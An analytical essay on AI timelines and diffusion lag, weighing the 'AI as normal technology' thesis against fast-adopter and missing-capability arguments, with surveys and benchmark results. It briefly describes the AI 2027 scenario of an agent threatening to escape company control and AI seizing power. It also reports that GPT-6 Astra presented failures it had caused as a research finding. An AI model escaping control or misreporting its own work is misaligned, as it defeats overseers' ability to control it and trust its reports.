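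Their view of AI research has changed more. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere near recursive self-improvement and called the speed of progress in methods "not directly relevant" to AI's impacts. Now, with Rishi Bommasani, they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to measure progress towards self-improvement, partly to get early warning of AI's potential impacts. Such a warning would be of little use if the speed of research didn't affect those impacts. They still doubt that self-improvement is close, because AI does much better on tasks with easily checked answers than on open-ended ones, and the agents they tested could not yet do open-ended research.

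They also put more weight on reform. They criticise people who assume that superintelligence will sweep every obstacle away, among whom they count many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics. But they are just as critical of people who treat today's professions and regulations as fixed and want AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues treat finding a bottleneck as a "starting point" for asking whether somebody can safely widen it. The 2025 essay had already called for rules that would help AI spread, citing small drones, whose use rose rapidly in the United States after the aviation regulator settled the rules in 2016.

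This makes the lag less certain. If reform can shorten the delay, forecasting the impact date also requires forecasting politics. Suppose a ministry would take twelve years to adopt AI under its present procurement rules and five under better ones, and there is an even chance of reform. The average lag is eight and a half years, but a forecaster should expect the actual lag to be either five years or twelve.

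### Countries that spread technology well

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) influenced the normal technology thesis, argues that a country's advantage comes from spreading new technologies through its economy. Countries differ greatly in how well they can do this, and in Ding's account the difference strongly affects their growth and power. A country could therefore train the world's best model and gain less from it than a rival with better technical colleges and more adaptable firms.

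Ding's argument supports Narayanan and Kapoor against the view that the race ends when one company builds AGI. But it also suggests that the diffusion lag varies between countries. If one country adopts AI in eight years and another in twenty-five, a single date for AI's impact on the world leaves out most of what matters. Competition may also shorten the longer lag, because a government that sees a rival pulling ahead has a new reason to reform. It is uncertain whether that pressure works in years or decades, and air traffic control is not an encouraging example.

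### Could AI replace a bureaucracy?

If AI could simply replace government offices, governments would not need to adapt those offices to it. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argue against that possibility in *AI as Social Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026. One of them once asked somebody close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the American federal government, whether firing many experts would harm national security. The person replied that AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to abolish most of those jobs anyway.

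On that view, a bureaucracy exists to carry out its leaders' orders, and its main fault is that the orders get distorted on the way down. An AI that did exactly as it was told would be a better bureaucracy. Farrell and Shalizi reply that officials at every level also have to choose between goals that have no common measure. During the Depression, the US Work Projects Administration had to divide its spending between stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help. A computer can find the best way to reach a single measurable goal, but it can't calculate how much one of these goals is worth in terms of the other. People settle such questions by bargaining and adjusting to one another, much of it without going through the organisation's leaders.

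Their second argument is that statistical models, including language models, learn to do well on average but do somewhat worse on rare events as a result. When a welfare officer meets a family the rules were not written for, the officer may learn something about what the rules are for, while an algorithm may apply its usual categories with complete confidence. Farrell and Shalizi still expect AI to be very useful to governments. It could translate between the jargons of the army and the navy or bring together information scattered across field offices, and it might automate some processes completely. They deny only that AI, including any plausible AGI descended from today's technology, could make government "truly post-human".

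The argument about goals is convincing on who should decide, but it is less useful for judging how fast government could change. Human officials can't calculate the right trade-off either. They make a judgement and defend it. An AI could draft the judgement and the defence in a minute, but it lacks the authority to make the choice binding on people who lose by it. A minister might keep that authority and still run a department with a tenth of the staff. Farrell argues in an earlier essay, *Understanding AI as a social technology*, that a new technology sets off long political struggles over which changes should happen and who should gain from them, which is a better reason to expect delay. Farrell and Shalizi make no forecast from this. They think the consequences of AI are impossible to predict and would like people to stop arguing about timelines.

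### What would count against it

Narayanan and Kapoor regard their thesis as a very weak claim and say that many readers find it "almost tautological". In its weakest form, it says only that a long chain of events separates a better model from its effects, and that people can intervene in that chain. This would still be true if the whole chain took eighteen months and AI transformed the economy in that time, so it gives forecasters no reason to change their dates.

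The claim that the effects will take decades is different, and events could refute it. In *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum worries about having misunderstood how much change even this claim allows, since Narayanan seems to expect gradual progress towards something very like AGI over the next few decades. A forecaster with a median of 2050 could agree with nearly all of that. The disagreement is with people who expect the economy to be transformed by the mid-2030s.

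The thesis is partly advice. Second Thoughts reduces it to one prediction and one choice. The prediction is that there is no fast path to AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies. The choice is that people will not give up human supervision and other safety measures for speed. If governments and companies did give them up and AI spread in five years, Narayanan and Kapoor could say that people had ignored their advice. But the thesis would still have failed as a forecast, because a forecast has to allow for people making bad choices.

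Their prediction about forecasting and persuasion looks easier to test, but the result depends on which tools the human competitors have. The essay compares AI with teams of trained people who have simple automated tools, and the guide adds that advances in AI may also improve the human side. If the people may consult the best available model, AI can hardly ever beat them by much, and the prediction becomes very difficult to refute. A fair test would fix the people's tools in advance.

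The year 2027 begins in a few weeks, but the expectation for it is too vague to settle much, because people who watch AI laboratories and people who watch town halls could reach opposite verdicts. An uneventful 2027 would not show that the thesis was right, either, because many short timelines also allow for one. Evidence for slow diffusion will build up gradually, though evidence against it could arrive all at once. Suppose a reader thinks the slow view and a fast view equally likely. The fast view gives a 30% chance that AI will visibly have transformed the economy by the end of 2028, and the slow view gives practically none. If no such transformation happens, the probability of the fast view falls only from 50% to about 41%, but if one does, the slow view is all but ruled out.

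The best test would start from the date when AI becomes good enough for a particular kind of work. Narayanan and Kapoor are trying to make their evaluation project, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, detect when AI agents reach the level needed for large effects in a given field. They say their claims about outside barriers will come under much more strain once agents reach that level. In the 2025 essay, they had seen no rapid adoption of AI for consequential tasks, even where regulation didn't prevent it, and they called the rate of adoption a key thing to watch. If most large insurers let an AI system settle claims without a person checking each one within three years of it becoming good enough, that would be strong evidence against decades of delay in insurance. Similar results in medicine and law would make the general thesis very hard to defend. If the insurers were still running pilot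 projects after ten years, short-timeline forecasters would have to explain why.

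## The case that a few fast adopters are enough

Narayanan and Kapoor took much of their evidence from courts, hospitals and insurers. Scott Alexander and his colleagues reply in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that these are the most cautious adopters, and that the most aggressive ones will set the pace. They add that people use general AI without waiting for their institutions to approve it. They think only three adopters matter much for the largest consequences: AI companies, governments and militaries. If they are right, short timelines would be no less likely even if most of the economy took decades to adapt.

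### The hospital and the doctor

In Alexander's account, a hospital that wanted to predict sepsis in the 2010s had to hold meetings, pay a supplier millions, hire people to connect the tool to its records and train its doctors. A doctor who wants a second opinion from a chatbot only has to open one. Alexander, a doctor in the San Francisco Bay Area, does this regularly, as do a growing number of his colleagues. They often type in a treatment plan and ask the AI to check it for warning signs. He considers this a deeper use of AI than a sepsis score, though it has mostly bypassed institutions. Most specialised systems do need the kind of preparation he describes, but Epic's sepsis tool is not the best example because many hospitals could simply switch it on.

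Alexander and his colleagues also mention Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Two days before they started writing, an update led Grok to call itself "MechaHitler" and post violent abuse for hours. X briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. Fear of errors doesn't slow every adopter. But Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about decisions with serious consequences, and most people who ask a chatbot a question on social media risk very little.

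Whether the fastest adopter sets the pace depends on the event being forecast. Suppose five insurers take 1, 3, 8, 12 and 20 years to hand their claims over to AI. A disastrous error in an automated claims system needs only one adopter, so it could happen after a year. Employment in the industry probably won't fall much until the third insurer adopts, in year 8. Competition could bring that forward if the first insurer cut its premiums and the others had to match the cut or lose customers.

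### Checking the surveys

Alexander and his colleagues cite surveys of four groups to show that professionals aren't waiting for permission. The figures for doctors and lawyers are much weaker evidence than they look.

They write that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The figure comes from a poll of a little over 100 doctors by Fierce Healthcare, a trade publication, and Sermo, a social network for doctors. According to the American Hospital Association's *Are AI Chatbots Ready to Aid in Clinical Decision-Making?* (2024), only doctors who already used general-purpose language models could take part, so the poll doesn't show how common this use is among all doctors. Nearly all of those polled also checked the AI's answers in some way.

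The American Medical Association has surveyed doctors more broadly. *2 in 3 physicians are using health AI* (Henry, 2025) reported that 66% used some form of it in 2024, but that included software for billing codes. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) reported that the share had risen to 81% by 2026, in a survey of nearly 1,700 doctors. The most common use was summarising medical research, at 39%, and only 17% used AI to help with diagnosis. Figures for OpenEvidence, a medical AI tool, may better indicate how many doctors use AI regularly. Its makers estimate that 40% of American doctors use it every day, though they have an interest in a high number.

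Alexander and his colleagues cite a rise in AI adoption among lawyers from 19% to 79% in one year, a figure from a survey by Clio, which sells software to law firms. According to LawNext's *AI adoption by legal professionals jumps from 19% to 79%* (2024), 34% had adopted AI only minimally, 21% partially, 17% widely and 8% universally. The ABA Journal reported that an American Bar Association survey for the same year found that 30% of lawyers used AI.

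The claim has since become true of lawyers. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports that 30% of Texas attorneys used AI in 2024 and 62% in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) puts the figure at 83% among more than 700 lawyers. These figures all count any use. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), which comes closer to measuring intensity of use, found that the share of law-firm attorneys who used AI at least three times a week rose from 27% in 2025 to 47% in 2026.

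The best evidence that lawyers adopt AI before their firms do also comes from a vendor, the legal software company 8am, which surveyed more than 1,300 legal professionals in autumn 2025. LawNext's *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026) reports that 69% used general AI tools for work, but only 46% of firms had implemented them. More than half of the respondents said their firm offered no training in responsible AI use and had no plans to. However, 45% worked in solo practices, where there is hardly an institution separate from the lawyer. Some of the gap probably reflects how these lawyers interpreted the question of whether their "firm" had implemented AI.

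The figure for programmers is accurate. In Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), 62% of about 61,000 respondents said they currently used AI tools and 14% planned to start soon. The survey asked only whether people used the tools, so someone who used a coding assistant once a month counted as much as someone who used it all day. Our World in Data warns that the respondents are not a random sample, because regular visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports on heavier use. In April 2026, 37% of respondents used AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, at work every day, up from 14% in 2025.

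Alexander and his colleagues also write that 51% of government employees use AI daily or several times a week. Unlike the others, this figure measures frequency, but it describes senior staff and managers rather than ordinary employees. It comes from a survey of 445 of them by EY (2024), a consulting firm that sells AI advice to governments, and only 90 worked for the federal government. When Gallup surveyed public-sector employees in general at the end of 2025, 21% used AI daily or several times a week, according to Smart Cities Dive, and 43% used it at least a few times a year, according to Semafor's *More employees are using AI, survey finds*. The MissionSquare Research Institute surveyed 2,000 state and local employees in January 2025 and found that 17% used AI daily.

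Alexander and his colleagues predicted that all their numbers would only rise. They overstated the starting figures for doctors, lawyers and government staff, but they were right about the increase, since comparable surveys of all four groups show large rises.

None of these surveys shows how much work AI does. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that many people try AI but use it for only a small share of their working hours. Alexander and his colleagues answer that hours are a poor measure of importance, and give the example of Amazon, where the average person spends only a few minutes a week. A government official might need only one session with a chatbot to settle a policy that affects millions of people. This answer works for a forecast about important decisions but not for one about economic output, because a firm that uses AI for 2% of its work will usually gain only a little.

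### Three adopters

Of the three adopters, AI companies are the most important to the argument. They face little regulation, their staff are unusually good at using AI, and they can use a new model as soon as they have it. The AI Futures Project expects them to use AI to speed up their own research, which would remove most of the usual diffusion lag if it worked. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander says sceptics expect two kinds of bottleneck: those that slow AI research, such as a shortage of computing power, and those that keep AI from changing the economy, such as regulation or the time it takes to build factories. An AI company could get past the first kind while the second was still holding everyone else back.

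A few fast adopters wouldn't be enough if developers could improve AI only by letting millions of people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the driverless car, which has had twenty years of road trials. Alexander and his colleagues reply that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the twenty years mostly show how much data today's AI needs to learn. An AI that learned more from each example would need fewer trials. Alexander and his colleagues don't show that such an AI is coming soon, but they are right that the driverless car doesn't set a fixed limit on how fast AI can improve.

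The second adopter is government, especially politicians and their staff. Officials who rely on AI may let it influence how they regulate AI, which could make further adoption easier. The main example is the tariffs that President Trump announced in April 2025. Several news outlets suggested that AI had produced the tariff formula, because four popular models gave much the same one when people asked. The government denied it. Even if the story is true, it shows only that one person in the right office can spread an AI's advice very widely, not how fast the rest of the government changes.

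Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* counts more than 3,600 uses of AI that 41 federal agencies reported in 2025, up 69% in a year. Many were for back-office work, though others helped with benefits, health care and law enforcement. The number of projects doesn't measure how heavily people use them.

Alexander and his colleagues admit that they don't know the details of military use, but they point to what they say are $800 million in contracts between the Defense Department and four AI companies. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the equivalent contracts came more than a year later. But signing a contract is an early step in procurement, and the military still has to make the system work with its own data. In EY's survey, 57% of the fewer than 90 respondents from defence agencies named poor data infrastructure as an obstacle to wider use.

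So the evidence is much stronger for AI companies than for governments and armies. Both have budgets, tenders and old computer systems, like the institutions Narayanan and Kapoor describe. But they can also act very quickly in an emergency, and a general who thought a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might buy AI systems without a tender.

### Inside the company first

*AI 2027* follows the same order. A fictional company called OpenBrain builds Agent-1, which gets better at programming and takes over much of the company's engineering. That lets OpenBrain work faster and build Agent-2, a better AI researcher. By mid-2027, such systems are substantially speeding up AI research. By late 2027, Agent-4 makes a year's worth of research breakthroughs every week and threatens to escape the company's control. The most dramatic changes happen in one company's computers, before anyone has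 rebuilt the wider economy around AI.

The dates in the AI 2027 scenario were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, according to Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it with him, in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Lifland says they tried to make the scenario as plausible as they could while keeping it detailed, although a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the same group, gives a wider range, with self-improvement expected to take off within 2 to 10 years, or between 2027 and 2035.

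The group's dates moved earlier during 2026. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought them forward only slightly, but the group felt more confident in its model and evidence. Lifland and colleagues' latest forecast, in November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, is that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. Like most of the scenario, that milestone concerns work inside an AI company, and a company could reach it without any change in how hospitals or courts work.

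Kokotajlo, one of the best-known advocates of short timelines, could picture ordinary life changing late. When the scenario came out, a journalist asked him in an interview for The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) whether life in 2030 would still be recognisable. He wasn't sure, but he could imagine that if people kept AI under control, most lives would be largely the same, while robots worked with extreme efficiency in "special economic zones" nearby.

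### Would a calm economy be reassuring?

In an older form of the argument, regulation is part of the danger. In September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano debated whether AI would transform the economy before it became powerful enough to end the world. Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, expected world output to grow at its usual rate until AI killed everyone almost at once.

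In his view, rules already hold back much of the economy more than a lack of intelligence does. Scientists can design a vaccine in a day but need years to get permission to sell it. Laws that stop people from building houses would also stop AI from building them, and perfect machine translation would not open any borders. Useful but limited AI would therefore add little to growth, and only an AI powerful enough to get around the rules could change the trend. He imagined a company ending the world with technology that could also have produced a true self-driving car, a few years before regulators would have approved the car.

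Christiano said AI could help people make factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. He accepted that some places would refuse to build such things, but thought it unlikely that the whole world would. Yudkowsky replied that every developed country rejects open borders, so governments can all make the same mistake without planning to.

Christiano also argued that if a company could build a world-ending AI out of nowhere, other companies should be able to build products worth $100 billion a year out of nowhere. He expected AI to become steadily more valuable in many industries first, which would make investment rise quickly. This wouldn't require most people to change how they work. Google alone was already about 1% of the American economy, he said, and in his scenario Google and its peers might grow to 10 or 20%. On this view, a few fast adopters would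 be enough to show up in the growth figures.

Near the end, Christiano said his main update was that Yudkowsky did not expect surprise products even from a company that could end the world, because of regulation and general sluggishness. Yudkowsky's second reason was that he expected the dangerous AI to be the first to cross some threshold, as a nuclear pile suddenly sustains a chain reaction once it is large enough. His forecast depends on that second reason, because if AI improved gradually, regulation would still keep it out of housing and medicine, but programmers and chip designers could use each version as it came out. Yudkowsky himself thought a sudden jump in income was most likely in a lightly regulated business such as coding tools.

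So far, programmers have adopted AI in stages, as Christiano expected, though that doesn't rule out a threshold later. A calm economy is weak reassurance by itself, because total output includes so much that AI is not allowed to touch. It would be more reassuring if AI companies had few customers and little investment. Kokotajlo prefers to look at their market value rather than GDP for similar reasons. But a calm economy isn't evidence for Yudkowsky's view either, since we would also see one if AI never became very powerful. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view predicted nothing unusual until the very end, which left them with little to bet on.

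### Decisive events and ordinary life

Narayanan and Kapoor chose not to answer Alexander point by point because they thought he mostly talked past them. They have a good case on the surveys. Most tasks are mundane even in risky professions, and Narayanan and Kapoor think doctors should be exploring AI for second opinions, because even unreliable AI is good at catching errors. By that standard, Alexander is sensible to have AI check his treatment plans, but this doesn't mean doctors are about to hand over their decisions, since they still have to answer to malpractice law and professional codes.

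Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that one old delay has gone. People used to wait years for a computer or an internet connection to become affordable, but a company can now offer a new AI feature to hundreds of millions of people at once. They think this has probably made diffusion slightly faster, and that it feels much faster because people must keep deciding whether to use the latest feature. People still need time to learn to use it well and to reorganise work around it.

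The legal surveys fit that description. Lawyers have taken up AI without waiting for their firms, but their clients may still notice no difference. In Bloomberg Law's survey, 83% of lawyers used AI, but it had not transformed their efficiency. In 8am's survey, only 6% of respondents said that clients were asking for lower prices because of AI. The fast adopters have also put little pressure on the rest. Bloomberg Law found that competition was the main reason firms adopted AI, but in 8am's survey 39% of respondents felt no pressure to keep up with competitors and 29% felt very little. Only 17% felt none in firms with more than 20 lawyers, though respondents from those firms made up just 5% of the sample.

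Narayanan and Kapoor don't address Alexander's point about AI companies. Their argument about obstacles outside the AI matters less here, because a company can change its own research without the cooperation of institutions such as hospitals, and an army might then use the result without public approval. If AI can speed up AI research, Alexander's argument supports an early date for a few decisive events, such as the creation of superintelligence or an attempt to seize power with it.

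The fast-adopter argument does much less to support an early date for changes in ordinary life. Alexander and his colleagues concede that industry faces more barriers, especially where firms have to build robots and refit factories. They expect superintelligence to help, partly by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape, but that is a prediction about how persuasive AI will become, and surveys of chatbot use can't support it. Everyday life could also change early through disaster, if an AI seized power or a government used one to do so, because neither would have to wait for institutions such as law firms to change their rules.

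A forecaster can consistently expect AI companies to move fast and hospitals to move slowly, although Narayanan and Kapoor warn that people who mix their view with that of *AI 2027* risk contradicting themselves. Such a forecaster should give separate dates for the two kinds of change. For example, they might see a 40% chance of a decisive event by 2030 and think that half of such events would transform ordinary life immediately, either through disaster or because AI removed the obstacles to change. The chance of such a transformation by 2030 would then be about 20%.

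## The case that slow adoption shows missing ability

A third view is that hospitals and law firms make little use of AI mainly because it can't yet do their work. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, called diffusion lag "cope", a comforting excuse for what the models lacked. He was answering people who expected AGI soon and explained AI's small economic effect outside programming by saying that new technologies always take time to spread. Patel thought firms would adopt a truly capable AI very quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor also think models are less reliable than they look, but they expect institutions to hold back even good ones for years.

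### The hiring comparison

Companies hire people all the time, even though they can't easily tell good applicants from bad ones and a bad choice is expensive. An AI as able as a skilled employee would avoid most of this trouble. It could read a company's messages and documents in minutes and pick up the skills that the firm's other AI workers had learned. Once one copy had proved itself, the firm could start another. Patel reasons that if firms that hire every week still don't give those jobs to AI, the AI must be worse than the applicants.

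Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whom Patel quotes, makes the same point about immigrants. Skilled, experienced and enterprising people move to a new country and get to work at once, without anyone rebuilding the economy around them. Byrnes argues that AGI could do whatever they do. If so, the slow spread of electricity is a poor precedent, because AGI, unlike an electric motor, could find out for itself where it was needed.

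The comparison works less well for licensed professions. An experienced surgeon who moves to the United States usually has to pass exams and repeat years of hospital training before operating, and an AI surgeon would surely face at least as much resistance. Unlike an AI, an immigrant can also sign a contract and be sued. But most office work requires no licence, so the law does little to explain why a marketing department would turn down a capable AI.

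Patel also points out that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he thinks firms would spend trillions on AI that could do the same work. He put AI companies' revenue four orders of magnitude below those wages. That exaggerates the gap, since a ten-thousandth of $30 trillion is $3 billion, and OpenAI alone took in more than that in 2025. The gap is closer to a factor of about a thousand, which is still very large.

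Revenue is an imperfect measure of ability, though. Patel expects competition between AI companies to remain fierce, which could push the price of AI work far below the wages it replaced. In that case, a very capable AI might earn its makers fairly little. The amount of work firms hand over to AI would be a better measure than what they pay for it.

### Learning on the job

Patel thought the ability models most lacked was continual learning, or getting better at a job by doing it. He describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher called this a textbook problem and said they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way and the biologist will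 have some other small task next week. People are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each new lab or task.

AI companies were doing something close to that. They relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which here means rewarding a model when it reaches a result that a computer can check. Suppliers built practice environments in which models learned to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel took the spending on this training as a sign that the companies did not expect models to learn on the job soon, since a model that could do so would have little need to be taught Excel beforehand.

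One reply is that teaching a skill once is cheaper than having every customer's copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but says people underrate how much of a job depends on one company's ways of working. His inference from the spending is also weak because a company that expected to have a human-like learner in three years would still want something to sell in the meantime.

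A test of learning from experience offers more direct evidence that the ability is missing. The test, introduced in the July 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*, checks whether models improve as they repeatedly play a complex board game. The results suggested that AI struggles to do so. The test doesn't involve employers or regulators, so slow institutions can't explain the result.

In December 2025 Patel thought that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. He expected AGI, which he defined as AI that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, within a decade or two. Google's best model at the time was Gemini 3, and he admitted that if somebody had shown it to him in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of all knowledge work. When it didn't, he concluded that those jobs required more kinds of intelligence than he had realised.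 That was a fair response to the evidence, but treating every system that firms are slow to adopt as not yet capable would rule out a diffusion lag by definition.

### What firms never write down

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the Wharton School, replies that much of what makes firms work is unwritten. An AI could read every file in a company and never learn that the finance director ignores any report longer than a page, or that nobody has followed the official refund procedure since 2019. Greater intelligence wouldn't help, because those facts aren't in the files. A very able AI could therefore disappoint a firm for reasons that have more to do with the firm than with the AI's ability.

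Mollick does not think today's models are weak. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Mollick has called Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", meaning AGI with very uneven abilities.

But a new employee doesn't know about the finance director either. People learn such things by asking, watching and making mistakes, and after a few months they know most of what they need. If an AI could do the same, unwritten knowledge would slow it down about as much as it slows a new recruit. Mollick and Patel describe much the same obstacle but disagree about whether it lies in the firm or in the AI.

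The distinction matters to forecasters because if the obstacle is a missing ability, one research advance could remove it in thousands of firms at once, whereas if it lies in the firms, each has to do its own slow work of writing things down or changing how it makes decisions. Both causes probably contribute. New recruits learn partly because colleagues invite them to meetings and answer their questions, and a firm that lets an AI see only the shared drive hasn't given it the same chance to learn.

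### Freelance work without the bureaucracy

Researchers can separate the two explanations by giving AI real work in a setting where institutions hardly matter. A freelance project is close to ideal because the client has already written down what they want and supplied the files, and judges only the finished work.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 such projects, which professionals had already completed for pay. They include architecture, video animation, audio, product design and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. Poor quality was the most common fault, followed by incomplete or malformed work.

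So Patel, writing two months later, was largely right about this kind of work. The agents failed 39 times out of 40, which was reason enough for clients to avoid them, even without slow procurement or cautious lawyers.

The rate then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, less than eight months after the index appeared. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% (about 99 projects) for Fable 5.2 in November, and roughly 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

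Some of that rise came from better working conditions. By the time of the Fable 5 results, the testers were giving each model a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would. The Center for AI Safety found that the critic improved results because the working agents rated their own work too highly, but someone had to discover this and build the critic. A client who just pasted the brief into a chatbot would have got less from the same model, so even in these results, a little of what looks like missing ability is a delay in learning how to use the model.

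Checking AI output also still takes a lot of work. When asked to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed. The testers tried to replace their human judges with an AI judge, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human judges had passed 6.25%.

To see how this affects adoption, suppose a client would pay a professional $600 for a project. Trying an AI agent first costs $50, and having someone check the result properly costs another $100. If the AI succeeds, the client has spent $150 instead of $600. If it fails, the client has wasted the $150 and still needs the professional.

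| AI's success rate | Average saving from trying AI first |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | –$135 |
| 15.8% | –$55 |
| 25% | $0 |
| 41.3% | $98 |

Sensible clients would ignore the AI until it succeeded a quarter of the time, and then they would all have a reason to try it. Low use would have been the right response to low ability, but it would have hidden a sixfold rise in the success rate, from 2.5% to 15.8%. If such clients were still ignoring agents a few years after the rate passed 40%, Patel's explanation would no longer work, and some kind of lag would have to be the reason.

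A low score on the index is also more informative than a high one. Freelance projects are self-contained, so they leave out most of the company-specific learning that Patel cares about. An AI that fails at them probably can't do a job, but one that succeeds might still fail at a job because it doesn't learn how the company works.

### A willing employer

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on work that depends more on context. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October version of the test. The researchers took 11 tasks from the organisation's own work in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment design. They gave six models about as much background as a new employee would get, plus a workspace and a Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

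The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn against reading this as being 65% of the way to automation. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it, and the models may have met mostly the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

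Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reported on six models, including two newer ones. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. None of the six met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

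Few employers could be more willing to use AI than Epoch, so its results support Patel. Epoch also adopted AI with very little delay once the work was good enough. Hong and colleagues removed one task from the test, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that AI can already do well makes the test harder, so the scores somewhat understate how much of Epoch's work AI can do.

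However, the staff-work test allows one attempt and no help, so it measures only how good an AI is on its first day. A human recruit who designed a cluttered chart would get feedback and do better next time. Patel would say that the AI would do about as well on its tenth day as on its first. Epoch's board-game results make that plausible, but the staff-work test doesn't show it.

### Experienced developers

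Firms have adopted AI fastest in programming, so its benefit should be easiest to find there. In 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers, who worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use it, although they had predicted that it would cut their time by 24% and still believed afterwards that it had cut it by about 20%.

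Institutions weren't holding these developers back, because they chose their own tools and could ignore the AI whenever they liked. They had worked on their projects for about five years on average and knew much that wasn't in the code, which fits both Mollick's account and Patel's. The trial also gives us reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, suggested a speedup instead. Developers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though the uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

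AI tools seem to have gone from hindering this work to helping with it in about a year, and METR's November estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled suggests that they have improved a good deal since. The 2025 result was good evidence about the tools of early 2025, but a prediction for 2026 based on it would have been badly wrong.

### How much a quiet year should change a forecast

Patel argues that low use shows today's AI lacks important abilities, and that those missing abilities make AGI unlikely within a few years. The second step depends on what the last years before AGI would look like.

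Suppose a forecaster gives short timelines a 40% chance, and then a year passes with little visible change in the economy. If timelines are long, such a year was 95% likely. Out of 100 possible worlds, 40 have short timelines and 60 have long ones, and the quiet year happens in 57 of those 60. How the forecast should change depends on how many of the 40 short-timeline worlds would also have had a quiet year.

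| Chance of a quiet year if timelines are short | Quiet worlds with short timelines | All quiet worlds | New chance of short timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 28 | 85 | 33% |
| 20% | 8 | 65 | 12% |

Two people can therefore agree about everything they have observed and still end the year with very different views on timelines. Someone who expects the important progress to happen inside AI companies, as the AI Futures Project does, will put the chance of a quiet year at about 70% if timelines are short, so seeing one will hardly change their mind. In December 2025, Patel thought that AI close to human level would already be earning vast sums, which implies a chance nearer 20%. Pointing to the quiet year again can't settle the disagreement, because the two sides disagree about what the world would look like beforehand if timelines were short.

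Repeating the calculation every year would also be a mistake, because each quiet year may not be independent evidence. If AI companies are keeping their most important progress to themselves, a second year will be quiet for the same reason as the first and should count for much less. Counting it fully would lower the two answers to 27% and 3%.

Tests like the Remote Labor Index also make slow adoption less useful as evidence of missing ability. Someone who already knows that agents fail at 97.5% of the index's freelance projects learns little more about their ability from hearing that few clients use them. How fast the scores are rising is then more useful than the level of use.

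### Patel's change of mind

Patel moved his forecast to 2030 eleven months after dismissing diffusion lag. By then he had watched AI advance in mathematics and had come to think that AI research would progress in the same way, though he had not seen AI spread through the economy.

He recalls that in 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. He accepts Toby Ord's observation that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening up new fields, but a system without that ability still solved the prize problem.

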